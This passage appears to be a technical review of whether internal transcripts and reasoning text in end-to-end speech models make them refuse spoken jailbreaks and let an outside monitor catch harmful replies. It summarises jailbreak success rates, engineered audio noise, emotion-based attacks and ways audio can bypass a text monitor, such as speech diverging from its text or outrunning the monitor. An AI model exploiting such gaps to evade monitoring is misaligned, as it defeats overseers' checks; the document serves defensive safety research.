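# Internal text in end-to-end speech models as a safeguard against spoken jailbreaks

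## Why text inside a speech model might make it safer

Engineers build voice assistants, which people talk to and which answer aloud, in two main ways. A cascade runs three models in series: a speech recogniser transcribes the user's audio, a large language model writes an answer to the transcript, and a synthesiser turns the answer into sound. Only text passes from one model to the next. An end-to-end speech model, which may be one network or several trained together, takes in audio and produces speech without reducing the user's voice to a transcript alone.

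Many end-to-end models still generate text, as tokens that represent words or fragments of words. Internal text is any text that a speech model generates itself while it processes or produces speech. Request text is a transcript of what the user said, reply text is what the model is saying or is about to say, and reasoning text is the model's unspoken work toward an answer.

Developers have put a great deal of work into training language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in text. If a speech model uses text as an intermediate step between spoken input and spoken output, it is reasonable to hope that this training still protects it, much as it does in a cascade. But that hope rests on several assumptions, any of which could be false.

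### One request, two systems

Suppose a user says, "Tell me how to break into my neighbour's email."

In a cascade, the recogniser turns this into nine words, and the language model receives them exactly as if the user had typed them. In refusal training, developers give the model many harmful typed requests like this one and reward it for declining them. The model writes a refusal, and the synthesiser reads it out.

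In a cascade, a recogniser transcribes the speech and the language model receives only the transcript. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced an end-to-end model of that name, counts this "textual information bottleneck" among the main faults of cascades because it loses emotion, accent and background sounds. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sarcasm, where the tone can reverse the meaning of the words but the transcript keeps only the words. Cascades are also slow, since each model has to wait for the one before it. Even so, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes them as still widely used because they are modular and work with existing text models.

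Converting speech to text before it reaches the language model loses information, which is a fault in conversation but can help safety. An attacker can add engineered noise to a recording, but the noise either drops out or reaches the language model as wrong words. Ordinary noise shows the same effect. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared cascades with four end-to-end models on tasks such as sorting news by topic. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy. The end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tasks.

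Wrong words are a real problem, though. The usual measure is word error rate, for which *SoundBreak* (2026) gives the standard formula:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct the transcript, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If the recogniser misses "neighbour's", the transcript reads "Tell me how to break into my email", one word in nine is wrong, and the word error rate is 11 per cent. The language model may well explain how to recover a lost password. If the recogniser missed "me" instead, the error rate would be the same, but the model would probably still refuse. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that judge whether spoken conversations are safe, reports this weakness in automatic judges. Only a few words reveal the danger, so a small transcription error can remove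 them.

An end-to-end model instead divides the audio of the same sentence into frames, which are short time steps (80 milliseconds in Moshi, so three seconds of speech fill about 37 of them), and converts the frames into inputs for its language model. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts models by the type of input they use. Some use continuous features, which are long lists of numbers. Others use audio tokens, which are codes from a fixed set that each stand for a short slice of sound, and the language model processes these much as it processes words. Arora and colleagues add that some audio tokens mostly track the sounds of the language, while others keep enough detail to rebuild the voice and often come several to a frame. With either type of input, some of the speaker's accent and mood and the noise in the room can arrive mixed in with the words, and refusal training on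 typed requests never covered inputs like these.

The starkest evidence that end-to-end models can lose protection comes from an older benchmark, *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which put 520 harmful requests to a set of voice assistants. Two of them, a cascade and the end-to-end model LLaMA-Omni, used the same speech encoder, from OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, and the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The cascade refused 98.08 per cent of the spoken requests. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.46 per cent of the requests when they were given as text, but only 11.35 per cent when they were spoken. It could evidently still refuse harmful requests, but speech mostly failed to trigger those refusals.

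That number may partly reflect confused answers, because Chen and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases and counted a confused answer as a failure to refuse. LLaMA-Omni's accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions had also fallen to about the level of guessing. Qwen2-Audio, another end-to-end model, refused 96.73 per cent of the requests in both forms. Later studies found a smaller average difference between speech and text. Peng and colleagues tested twelve models and got harmful answers to 21.5 per cent of plain requests in audio, against 17.0 per cent in text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, found that leading models refuse about as often in speech as in writing when the harm is in the words.

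A jailbreak is an input built to get a harmful answer out of a model that would refuse the plain request. Researchers score jailbreaks by their attack success rate, which *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, as judged by an evaluator. Across ten open models, plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time. When Feng and colleagues tried many spoken versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked, the rate rose to 45.8 per cent. Some of the rise comes from having more tries, and some versions also changed the language. But many of the variations were in voice and delivery, which a cascade's language model would never have received.

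None of this makes the cascade safe. In *'From Prompt to Perturbation'*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an automated attack that adapted to each system over several rounds. Its final success rate was 0.834 against a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2, and 0.883 against the end-to-end Qwen2-Audio. They used only 21 requests, so the small difference between the systems means little. But the high rate against the cascade shows that persuasive wording still works after transcription. Even if internal text did everything its supporters hope, it would only make a speech model as safe as a cascade.

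### The argument in four premises

The case for internal text as a safeguard needs a monitor as well as a model. A monitor is a separate program that reads the text and can stop the audio. With that added, the case has four premises:

1. The model writes the content that matters as text.
2. Refusals learned from text act on that text.
3. The speech has the same meaning as the text.
4. A monitor can read the text soon enough to act.

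A cascade comes close to meeting all of these premises by design. Its language model receives only text and was trained to refuse using text, and its synthesiser reads out only the written answer. A monitor can check the whole answer before the synthesiser speaks it. In an end-to-end model, each premise may or may not hold, and the request about the neighbour's email shows what happens when one is false.

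The model might leave "neighbour's" out of the request text it writes, or write no request text at all. Either way, there is no harmful text to trigger a refusal or for a monitor reading the transcript to find. Sometimes the danger comes from something the words don't convey, such as the speaker's age. Wang and colleagues describe a child who asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Even a perfect transcript of that request is harmless, but step-by-step instructions are a bad answer. The strongest speech models they tested could usually identify such cues when asked directly, yet often failed to act on them. Strong text models responded well once somebody had written the cue into the transcript, for instance by adding that the speaker is a child. So premise 1 may require more than a transcript of the words.

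Billa has a measure that makes this precise. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct output. The acoustic surplus is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I(A; Y) is the mutual information between A and Y, that is, how much knowing the audio reduces one's uncertainty about the correct output. Billa applies the measure to ordinary tasks, but it carries over easily to safety if Y is whether the assistant ought to refuse. For the email request the surplus is close to zero, because the words settle the matter. For the child and the light bulb it is large, and a bare transcript will not do.

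Premise 2 fails if the model transcribes the email request correctly and then explains how to carry it out. There is some reason to expect the premise to hold. Billa examined the internal states of two end-to-end models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and found words from the transcript emerging in the later layers, although neither model had written out a transcript. Erasing the part of those states that predicts text reduced accuracy to almost nothing on every task, while erasing a random part of the same size did far less damage. If speech models already rely on something like text, refusals learned from text might carry over to speech. However, Billa's tasks, which covered things like topic and sentiment, did not include refusal.

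LLaMA-Omni shows that a model can generate text before speech and still rarely refuse. Arora and colleagues describe it as a model that predicts text first and then generates speech tokens from that text. Chen and colleagues scored its written answers rather than its audio, so the 11.35 per cent refusal rate applies to the text.

Premise 3 fails if the reply text reads "I can't help with that" while the audio contains harmful instructions, a mismatch called a text-speech split. In a cascade, this would require a badly broken synthesiser. But in an end-to-end model, the part that produces the audio may have access to more than the reply text, including the user's voice. Training encourages the speech to follow the text but doesn't guarantee that it will.

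The last premise is that the text runs far enough ahead of the voice for the monitor to act in time. If the monitor needs half a second to reach a verdict and the text is only a tenth of a second ahead, the user hears the first words before the monitor can cut the sound, even when the reply text openly contains the instructions and the speech matches it. That delay may be tolerable for a long set of instructions, but it is too long for a password or an address.

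### Refusing and being monitored

People who hope internal text will make speech models safer may have either of two easily confused claims in mind.

One claim is that the text makes the model itself refuse. For this to work, the harm has to appear in the text (premise 1), the text has to trigger a refusal (premise 2), and the refusal has to carry over into the speech (premise 3). The claim doesn't need premise 4, since nobody outside the model has to read the text.

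The other claim is that the text gives an outside monitor something to read. This needs premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 drops out because the monitor does the judging, and it could do so for a model that had no refusals at all. (A monitor that read only request text could manage without premise 3 as well, at the price of knowing nothing about the answer.)

Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. LLaMA-Omni's written answers were strong evidence against the idea that text brings refusals with it, but a monitor could easily have found harmful replies in them, provided that the speech followed the text. The opposite case is just as possible. A company could sell a model that refuses reliably on the basis of its own request text but never give customers or auditors access to that text, which would leave outsiders with no text to monitor.

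Both claims rely on premises 1 and 3, so refusals and a monitor are only partly independent as layers of defence. The monitor can catch a harmful answer that the model writes when it should have refused. But if the harm never appears in the text, or if the audio departs from it, both layers can fail on the same request.

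## Text about the request: transcripts and reasoning

Premise 1 holds on the user's side of a conversation only if the model writes down what the user asked. Many end-to-end models don't; Moshi, for instance, writes out its own words but not the user's. A model produces text of the request only if developers have trained it to, and SpeechGPT is an early and clear example.

### Transcribe, answer, speak

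Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SpeechGPT*, took the text-only language model LLaMA and added audio tokens to its vocabulary, so that a single network could read and write both words and sounds. They then taught it to handle spoken requests by a method they named chain of modality: the model generates text first and then speech conditioned on that text, all in one sequence. The sequence has three labelled parts, always in this order:

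1. the question as text, which is the model's transcript of the request
2. the answer as text
3. the answer as audio tokens, which a separate network turns into sound

If all goes well, the model transcribes the nine-word request about the neighbour's email, writes a refusal, and then generates the audio tokens for that refusal.

Zhang and colleagues built their training examples from 37,969 exchanges in a text dialogue dataset, all with replies shorter than 35 words, and converted both sides of each exchange into audio tokens. The prompt in each example lists the steps of transcribing, thinking and speaking. They trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction, which rewards it for producing the right three parts in the right order but doesn't require the answer to depend on the transcript alone. Google's related model, Spectron, also transcribes, continues in text and then speaks,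 but it uses spectrograms (charts of how strong each frequency is over time) instead of audio tokens.

Zhang and colleagues offer a few sample dialogues as evidence that SpeechGPT behaves well. In one, a user asks how to cheat their parents, and the model advises against it. That is encouraging, but it's only one mild request, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the model on a set of harmful requests.

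### The audio that remains in view

Let x be the user's audio, q the transcript, a the text answer and u the speech. The probability that the model produces a particular transcript, answer and stretch of speech is

p(q, a, u | x) = p(q | x) · p(a | x, q) · p(u | x, q, a)

The first factor covers transcription, the second covers answering and the third covers speaking. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any model that writes in this order. The second factor, p(a | x, q), depends on the audio x as well as the transcript q. In a cascade, the language model never receives the audio, so this factor becomes p(a | q). In SpeechGPT, the audio tokens are still in the sequence when the model writes its answer, so manipulated sound can change the answer even when the transcript is perfect.

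In a hypothetical attack on the earlier email request, an attacker adds engineered noise to the recording, and the model still transcribes all nine words correctly. With invented figures for illustration, the model gives a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time when the same words are typed, but 30 per cent of the time when its input includes the noise. Because the transcript is correct, checking it would not reveal the attack.

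Now suppose the noise sometimes makes transcription itself fail, so that "neighbour's" drops out of the request text. That error would mislead a cascade too. A model that still has the audio might do better than the cascade by picking up the missing word from the sound and refusing. It might also do worse, if the innocent-looking transcript fails to trigger a refusal while the audio still steers the answer toward the neighbour's account.

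To get the overall risk, one adds up over the possible transcripts:

p(harmful answer | x) = Σ p(q | x) · p(harmful answer | x, q), summed over q

If the transcript is right 90 per cent of the time, and a wrong one leads to a harmful answer half the time in either system, the cascade's risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 7 per cent, mostly from wrong transcripts. The risk for the model that keeps the audio is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 32 per cent, mostly from cases where the transcript was right. Better transcription would therefore greatly reduce the cascade's risk but barely change the other model's.

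Speech translation provides the cleanest measurements of how much real models still use the audio once they have a transcript. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) trained a model to transcribe English speech and then translate the transcript. They could run the same model with the audio still available during translation or with only the transcript. They estimated that the audio accounted for about 2 per cent of the influence on each translated word. They also replaced fragments of the transcript with fluent nonsense, so that a sentence about the Moon's crust began with the sun shining. Translation quality fell at almost the same rate with or without the audio.

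So a model may have the audio and largely ignore it. In that case I(a; x | q), the information the audio gives about the answer once the transcript is known, would be close to zero, and the model would behave like a cascade. But Romero-Díaz and colleagues measured this on ordinary speech, and a low average there is little evidence of safety, because an attacker looks for the unusual recordings on which the audio does matter.

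Training can also make a model rely more on the audio. When Romero-Díaz and colleagues corrupted the transcripts in a quarter of the training examples, the audio's contribution rose to about 5 per cent, and the model still translated well with 30 per cent of the transcript's words replaced. This is an improvement for translation. In a voice assistant, the same training would help the model notice that "neighbour's" was missing from the transcript, but it would also give engineered noise more influence over the answer.

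Models that write no transcript differ just as much in how far they act on the words alone. Billa compared each end-to-end system's answers, one by one, with those of a cascade that paired the recogniser Whisper with the same language model the system contained. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Ultravox agreed with its cascade at 0.93 on sorting news by topic, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade at only 0.54 on judging whether a film review was positive. One therefore can't assume that a speech model behaves like a cascade without checking that model.

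Some evidence suggests that tone of voice affects safety too. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) synthesised 520 harmful requests in six emotions, keeping the words and the speaker the same, and had human annotators check the results. Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time whatever the emotion. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave them to 3.3 per cent of neutral requests and 8.0 per cent of angry ones, rising to 16.9 per cent when the anger was intense. A perfect transcript of each request would be the same in every emotion. But anger might also make words harder to recognise, and the study reports no transcripts from the models, so the extra unsafe answers could come from the tone itself or from misrecognised words.

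### Hiding the audio after transcription

Blocking access to the audio tokens once the model has written its transcript may not remove the sound's influence. A transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, computes an internal state for each transcript token while it still has access to the audio, and those states can retain traces of the sound. To remove these traces, the model has to start again from only the text, as the translation model did when Romero-Díaz and colleagues ran it on transcripts alone.

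Done properly, this replaces p(a | x, q) with p(a | q). Noise that doesn't change the transcript can no longer affect the written answer, and a monitor that reads the request text sees everything the user's recording contributed to it. The model also gets the request in the form that refusal training covered. (The third factor still contains x, so the voice that speaks the answer would need the same treatment.)

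Leaving out the audio did not reduce quality in ordinary translation, where the base model averaged 87.0 out of 100 without the audio and 86.7 with it. It did lower scores on sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis. On these, the version trained on corrupted transcripts scored 15.4 without the audio and 17.7 with it. Its score was low even with the audio, so it had little skill to lose.

Losing the audio could matter more for safety, because a model that has discarded it can't tell that a child is asking about the light bulb or recover a word that the transcript dropped. As a compromise, the model could decide twice, once from the transcript alone and once with the audio, and refuse if either decision is a refusal. That would catch both the child's request and the noisy recording, but it would take more computation and probably lead to more refusals of harmless requests.

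Replacing the audio with a transcript may add little protection if a model's developer has already defended it against spoken attacks. *AHELM* (2025), an audio-model benchmark, includes a set of spoken jailbreaks originally aimed at GPT-4o. Three cascades that passed transcripts to GPT-4o refused 97.8 to 98.9 per cent of them, and OpenAI's own audio models refused 96.7 to 99.4 per cent. *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI had patched this weakness, so the result may not extend to other attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni refused only about half, so a transcript could help them much more if the problem is the audio rather than the wording.

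### Refusals with and without transcription

A simple, direct test would give one speech model the same harmful recordings with and without an instruction to transcribe them first, and count the refusals in each case. A third run, with the audio hidden after transcription, would show how much the model's continued access to the audio matters. A fourth, with a correct transcript supplied by hand, would show how much recognition errors matter. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, although the literature is growing fast and one may well exist.

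The closest study is an older one on training. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) built speech models that answer in text, and trained some of them to transcribe 2,500 hours of speech before teaching them to answer questions. They then played each model 360 recordings of harmful questions, read by 15 people, and used the language model Claude 2.1 to judge whether each answer was safe and whether it was relevant.

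Transcription training raised the share of answers that were both safe and relevant from 60.8 to 81.1 per cent for the model built on Mistral-7B. Safety alone rose by 18 points and relevance alone by 10, so the model gave fewer harmful answers as well as staying on topic more often. The model built on Flan-T5 had almost no room for improvement, and its share was 97.5 per cent with or without the training.

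This is decent evidence that a model refuses better when it recognises words better, but it's weak evidence about internal text, because none of these models writes a transcript when it answers. Peri and colleagues also gave them safety training with spoken requests, so the refusals didn't have to carry over from text to speech. Transcription training didn't protect the Flan-T5 model from engineered noise, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with or without that training.

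Peri and colleagues also tested SpeechGPT. When questions were spoken instead of typed, the share of safe answers rose from 53.3 to 61.3 per cent, but the share of relevant answers fell from 97.8 to 73.9 per cent, and the share that were both safe and relevant fell from 53.3 to 43.9 per cent. Misrecognition is the likely reason. In one of the study's examples, a speech model receives a question about laundering money and replies with general facts about lending money, which is harmless but not a refusal.

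The emotion study found the same pattern in SpeechGPT. Feng and colleagues found that the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase rose from 8.9 per cent for typed requests to between 22 and 35 per cent for spoken ones, depending on the emotion. Yet the share that a judge model rated unsafe fell from 19.0 per cent to between 13 and 18 per cent, as one would expect of a model that often loses track of the question. A refusal phrase also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. More answers to typed requests were unsafe than lacked a refusal phrase, so at least a tenth of those requests got both a refusal phrase and harmful content. Neither study reports SpeechGPT's transcripts, which are the only way to settle whether it lost track of the spoken questions.

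Prompting experiments come close to the missing test, but they do not ask the model to transcribe the request first. One of the defence prompts that Peng and colleagues used tells the model to examine the audio for signs of harmful activity before it processes the instruction. The model can do this, or fail to, without writing down any of the request. In the 2026 jailbreak study, Feng and colleagues found that a prompt of this general kind cut the success rate of repeated attempts with varied voices from 45.8 to 9.8 per cent, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1 to 46.1 per cent. An experiment on transcribing first would have to count such refusals too, because they make the model less useful.

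### The wait for the first word

SpeechGPT has to finish its text answer before it can begin to speak, which Zhang and colleagues list among its limitations. They give no timings, but Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-Omni-Reasoner*, put the speed of modern speech models at over 100 tokens per second on a graphics processor. As a rough estimate, at 100 tokens per second and four tokens to every three words, transcribing the email request and writing a 35-word reply would take about 0.6 seconds. With a 300-word reply, the user would wait in silence for about four seconds.

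The delay lets a monitor check the complete reply text before the user hears anything. But it is a serious problem in conversation, especially if the model also has to reason before it answers. Much recent work therefore tries to generate the text while the model is listening or talking.

### Reasoning that the model does not speak

A transcript records only the words of a request. Reasoning text could also include the reason the request is dangerous, for instance that the account belongs to someone else. How useful reasoning text is as a safeguard depends a good deal on when the model writes it.

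Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, retrained Moshi so that its text stream held a transcript of the user, running 480 milliseconds behind the voice, then unspoken reasoning, then the text of the reply. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 30.2 to 77.7 per cent, but reached only 55.8 per cent when they left the transcript out of the training. The gain from the transcript is some evidence that transcribing a request might also help the model recognise when it is harmful. Their benchmarks cover science, maths, everyday physical and social reasoning, and factual questions, but not refusals.

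To save time, Shih and colleagues also taught the model to start reasoning before the user had finished. They needed a measure of how much of a question is enough, and defined the completeness of its first p words as

ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ X_p) / D(X_N ‖ X_0)

N is the number of words in the question, X_p is the probability that a language model assigns to the reasoning and answer after p words, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Completeness is 0 before the first word and 1 after the last. In the training examples, the reasoning begins at the first word where completeness reaches a threshold such as 0.95.

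This works well for questions like "What is the capital of France?", where the last word decides the answer, so the model has to wait for it. It's less reassuring for safety. Suppose a user asks how to reset an email password without the registered phone, then adds that the account is the neighbour's. The model has nearly everything it needs to answer before the addition, but the addition is the reason to refuse. Shih and colleagues found that, after the first round of training, the model often failed to update its reasoning when new information arrived. They reduced these failures with preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

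A second use of preference tuning shortened the reasoning. On the easy science questions, the gap between the end of the question and the start of the reply fell from 49 tokens to 12, or from about four seconds to one at Moshi's 80 milliseconds per token. Accuracy didn't fall. But a monitor would have less to read, and the training didn't reward the model for keeping the parts that a monitor would need.

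Mini-Omni-Reasoner reasons while it talks. It repeatedly generates two tokens of its reply and then eight tokens of reasoning, and a second network turns only the reply tokens into sound. The sequence contains no transcript of the user. The model produces text much faster than anyone can listen to it, so the speech has no gaps. Xie and colleagues recognise that the main danger is the speech getting ahead of the reasoning. They trained the model to open with harmless filler while the reasoning catches up, and removed training examples in which an answer came before the steps that justified it. All of those examples were maths problems, as were the tests. With a harmful request, the first spoken tokens would come before any reasoning, and a model whose reasoning led it to refuse halfway through an answer would already have spoken the first half.

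*RetroThinker* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets Moshi correct its reasoning as it goes. After each step, the model writes a marker for right or wrong, and if the step was wrong, it writes a new version before continuing. The text keeps both the mistake and the correction. In one example, the user says that a rug is 5 feet wider than a chair and only at the end says that the chair is 3 feet wide. The model starts reasoning before the user finishes and writes that the rug is 5 feet wide, then marks this as wrong and works out that it is 8 feet wide.

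The same ability could be useful for safety. A model that had begun to plan an account recovery could mark the plan as wrong on reaching the word "neighbour's", before saying any of it aloud. A monitor would need to treat such text with care, because a harmful step that the model later rejects looks much like one it will use. The corrections aren't yet reliable, since in 42 per cent of revisions the new step was logically identical to the old one. They also delay replies. Before the researchers trained the model to be brief, replies began 9 to 10 seconds after the user stopped speaking, compared with 6 to 7 seconds without corrections. RetroThinker's only benchmark is spoken primary-school maths, so it hasn't been tested on harmful requests.

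All three groups made their training data from text datasets, with synthetic voices reading the questions aloud. The reasoning in that data therefore deals only with the words of a question, not how someone said them, so it would not have taught the models to write, for example, that the speaker sounds like a child.

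## Text of the reply: how it is generated and how the speech depends on it

The version of Moshi that transcribed its user was a research modification. The original writes text only for its own speech, and it writes each word at about the moment it begins to say it. In every frame, the model predicts a text token just before it predicts the audio tokens, a method Défossez and colleagues call inner monologue. Premise 3, that the speech has the same meaning as the text, depends on how the text and the speech are connected.

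### Seventeen tokens every 80 milliseconds

Moshi takes in and produces sound through Mimi, a neural codec that compresses audio into tokens and rebuilds audio from them. Mimi turns each 80-millisecond frame of a voice into eight tokens, each from a set of 2,048 codes. One semantic token represents the sounds of the language, and seven acoustic tokens represent the finer detail of the voice.

Two people are talking, so to speak, and one of them also writes. Every frame therefore holds 17 tokens:

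- one text token for Moshi's own words
- eight audio tokens for Moshi's voice
- eight audio tokens for the user's side of the conversation

Two transformers process these tokens. The Temporal Transformer, which is much the larger, started out as Helium, a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters, and it runs once per frame. The Depth Transformer has only 6 layers to the other's 32, and it works through the tokens within a single frame. For frame s, the model goes through these steps:

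1. The Temporal Transformer takes in all 17 tokens of the previous frame and, drawing on the frames before that, computes a context vector z_s, a long list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far.
2. One further layer converts z_s into a probability for each possible text token, and the model samples one of them, w_s.
3. The Depth Transformer receives z_s and w_s and samples the semantic token of Moshi's voice.
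4. The Depth Transformer then samples the seven acoustic tokens one by one, each with access to the tokens it has already chosen in that frame.
5. The user's actual audio fills the last eight places.

If c_{s,1} to c_{s,8} are the audio tokens of Moshi's voice, the probability of everything the model generates in one frame is

p(w_s, c_s | past) = p(w_s | z_s) · Π p(c_{s,k} | z_s, w_s, c_{s,1}, …, c_{s,k−1}), with the product over k = 1 to 8

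Each audio factor contains both the text token w_s and the context vector z_s. The sound generator receives the text token directly, which strongly favors speech that follows the text. But it also receives the context vector, which depends on everything so far, including the user's audio.

Suppose that z_s gives the word "can't" a probability of 60 per cent and "can" a probability of 40 per cent, and the model samples "can't". The Depth Transformer then receives the text token for "can't", but z_s still holds traces of "can". The model learns to follow the sampled token because the text in its training data is a transcript of the accompanying speech, and the two differ only where there are transcription errors. One would therefore expect the speech to match the text nearly always, although the architecture does not guarantee it.

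The acoustic tokens run one frame behind the semantic token, a delay that made the generated speech clearer in tests. Because of this delay, Moshi can't play a frame's sound until it has finished the next frame, which gives it a theoretical response time of 160 milliseconds (about 200 in practice). A text token also exists roughly 80 milliseconds before anyone can hear the start of its word.

### A refusal, frame by frame

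English speech contains about three or four text tokens per second, but Moshi has 12.5 frames per second, and each frame needs a token in the text stream. Two special tokens fill the gaps. A padding token means that no new word starts in this frame, and an end-of-padding token means that one starts in the next. Défossez and colleagues found that the end-of-padding token helped because it lets the model predict when the next word starts before predicting which word it is.

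Suppose Moshi turns down the request about the neighbour's email with "I can't help with that." With invented timings, and assuming that "can't" takes two tokens, the text stream might look like this:

| Frame | Text stream | Moshi's voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | end of padding | silence |
| 2 | I | "I" begins |
| 3 | end of padding | "I" ends |
| 4–5 | can, 't | "can't" begins |
| 6–7 | padding, end of padding | "can't" ends |
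| 8 | help | "help" begins |
| 9–11 | padding, padding, end of padding | "help" ends |
| 12 | with | "with" begins |
| 13 | end of padding | "with" ends |
| 14 | that | "that" begins |
| 15–17 | padding, padding, padding | "that" ends |

The refusal lasts 1.36 seconds. Eleven of its 17 text tokens (65 per cent) are fillers, about the share that Défossez and colleagues report for English conversation.

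The text token for "help" appears in frame 8. For the next three frames, the text stream contains only fillers while the model produces the rest of the word. During those frames, the Depth Transformer can identify the word only from the context vector, which also carries the user's audio. So even when the speech matches the text perfectly, much of the connection between them passes through that vector.

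An operator can also use the text stream to control when Moshi starts speaking. Forcing an end-of-padding token into the stream makes Moshi talk immediately, and Défossez and colleagues used this to make the model answer test questions on cue.

### No transcript of the user

Moshi writes no text for the user's stream. While the user talks, Moshi's text stream fills with padding, and the model holds the user's words only as audio tokens and the representations the Temporal Transformer computes from them. Défossez and colleagues explain that transcribing the user in real time would be difficult, and that relying on an outside recogniser would contradict their aim of building a speech-to-speech model.

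Moshi's inner monologue is therefore a draft of its own speech, not a transcription of the input, which strictly limits its use as a safeguard. While the user made the email request, a log of the text stream would show only fillers. If Moshi then replied, "Sure, start with the password reset page," the log would contain ordinary advice about a lost password, without the word "neighbour's".

The lack of a transcript of the user's speech is a design choice, since Moshi does learn something about transcribing other people. In its first stage of audio training, on 7 million hours of mostly English recordings, the text stream held the words of everyone in the recording. In later stages, Défossez and colleagues picked one speaker per recording to play Moshi's part and kept only that speaker's words. The first stage may help explain why Shih and colleagues could retrain Moshi to transcribe its user.

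Moshi learns to predict the user's audio tokens as well as its own. In a live conversation, it discards those predictions and uses the user's real audio, so a monitor cannot read them.

### The delay decides which one leads

Inner monologue aligns each word's text with the start of its sound, but the model can also generate one ahead of the other. Whichever comes first determines the words. If the audio comes first, the text can only transcribe it, while if the text comes first, the audio has to express the words already written.

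Défossez and colleagues showed this by training two variants of the model, one with the text 2 seconds late and the other with the audio 2 seconds late. The network and the training objective stayed the same.

When the text lagged behind the audio, they fed in real recordings, ignored the model's own audio predictions and let it generate only text. This turned the model into a speech recogniser, with a word error rate of 5.7 per cent on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings. When the audio lagged behind the text, they turned the model into a speech synthesiser by feeding in written words and letting it choose the padding between them and generate the sound. A separate recogniser transcribed the synthetic speech with a word error rate of 4.7 per cent, though some of those errors were probably the recogniser's.

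Specialised systems did better on both tasks. A streaming recogniser with a similar delay reached 3.6 per cent, and the best synthesiser in the comparison reached 1.81 per cent, though it needed the whole text before it could start. The synthesis result is still encouraging for premise 3, because it shows that a network of Moshi's type can speak the text nearly as written when the text is well ahead of the speech.

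Moshi itself runs with a delay of zero. Within each frame it samples the text token before the audio tokens, so the text leads by a fraction of a frame instead of 2 seconds. The synthesiser's accuracy does not show that Moshi's speech follows its text equally well, because the synthesiser had fixed sentences to read, whereas Moshi makes up its words as it goes.

Parts of Moshi's training also weaken the link between text and sound. In the first audio stage, the delay between them varied at random, with the audio up to 0.6 seconds ahead of the text or behind it. Défossez and colleagues also hid the text tokens 30 per cent of the time, which trains a model to keep speaking sensibly without them. Later stages fixed the delay at zero, but the word timings came from an automatic recogniser, and an error of a single frame would put the start of a word's sound ahead of its text. Nobody seems to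 have measured how often Moshi determines a word in the audio before generating its text.

### What the monologue adds

The text stream adds very little computation, since the model handles 17 tokens per frame instead of 16, but it has a large effect on what Moshi can say. In one experiment, Défossez and colleagues gave versions of the model 3 seconds of speech to continue and transcribed the results. Adding the text stream increased the average transcript from 602 to 1,920 characters. Length is a useful sign here because weak speech models tend to trail off into silence. The longer transcripts were also more predictable under a separate text model, which suggests better-formed language.

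They then tested with spoken general-knowledge questions from three collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and Helium's score on the same questions in writing.

| Model | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without inner monologue | 9.2 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| Moshi with inner monologue | 26.6 | 62.3 | 22.8 |
| Helium, questions in text | 32.3 | 75.0 | 56.4 |

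Accuracy roughly tripled on all three. Moshi's training also included batches of pure text, but these explain little of the gain, since a version with the monologue and without those batches still scored 23.2, 61.3 and 18.3. The most likely explanation is that Helium learned its facts as text, and generating text helps the speech model retrieve them. It doesn't retrieve all of them, as the TriviaQA scores show. Défossez and colleagues found that Moshi struggled there with long or unusually structured questions, which its conversational training had not covered.

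This is good evidence that internal text improves the content of speech, but the test doesn't measure refusal. Every question in it has a correct answer, and the model scores by giving that answer. To refuse, a model must recognise that an answer would do harm and withhold it, and a model can get much better at answering questions without getting any better at that. Better access to Helium's knowledge could even make a harmful answer more accurate.

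It is also unclear what refusals Moshi had to recover. Helium learned from encyclopaedias, scientific articles and web pages. Moshi's examples of refusing came in the last stage of its training, as synthetic spoken conversations in which a user asks for something unethical and Moshi declines. Défossez and colleagues gave Moshi a safety score, but they scored only its text and didn't test a version without the monologue. A simple experiment would be to put harmful spoken requests to Moshi with and without the monologue and judge the audio of the replies.

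### What the speech generator receives

Other models connect text and speech differently, and for premise 3 the most useful comparison is what the part that generates the speech receives besides the reply text. With x for the user's audio, a for the text of the answer and u for the speech, as before, the quantity of interest is

I(u; x | a)

The measure is how much the user's audio still reveals about the reply speech to someone who already knows the reply text. It is zero in a cascade whose synthesiser receives only text. A value above zero means the user's audio can affect the speech by a route the text doesn't show.

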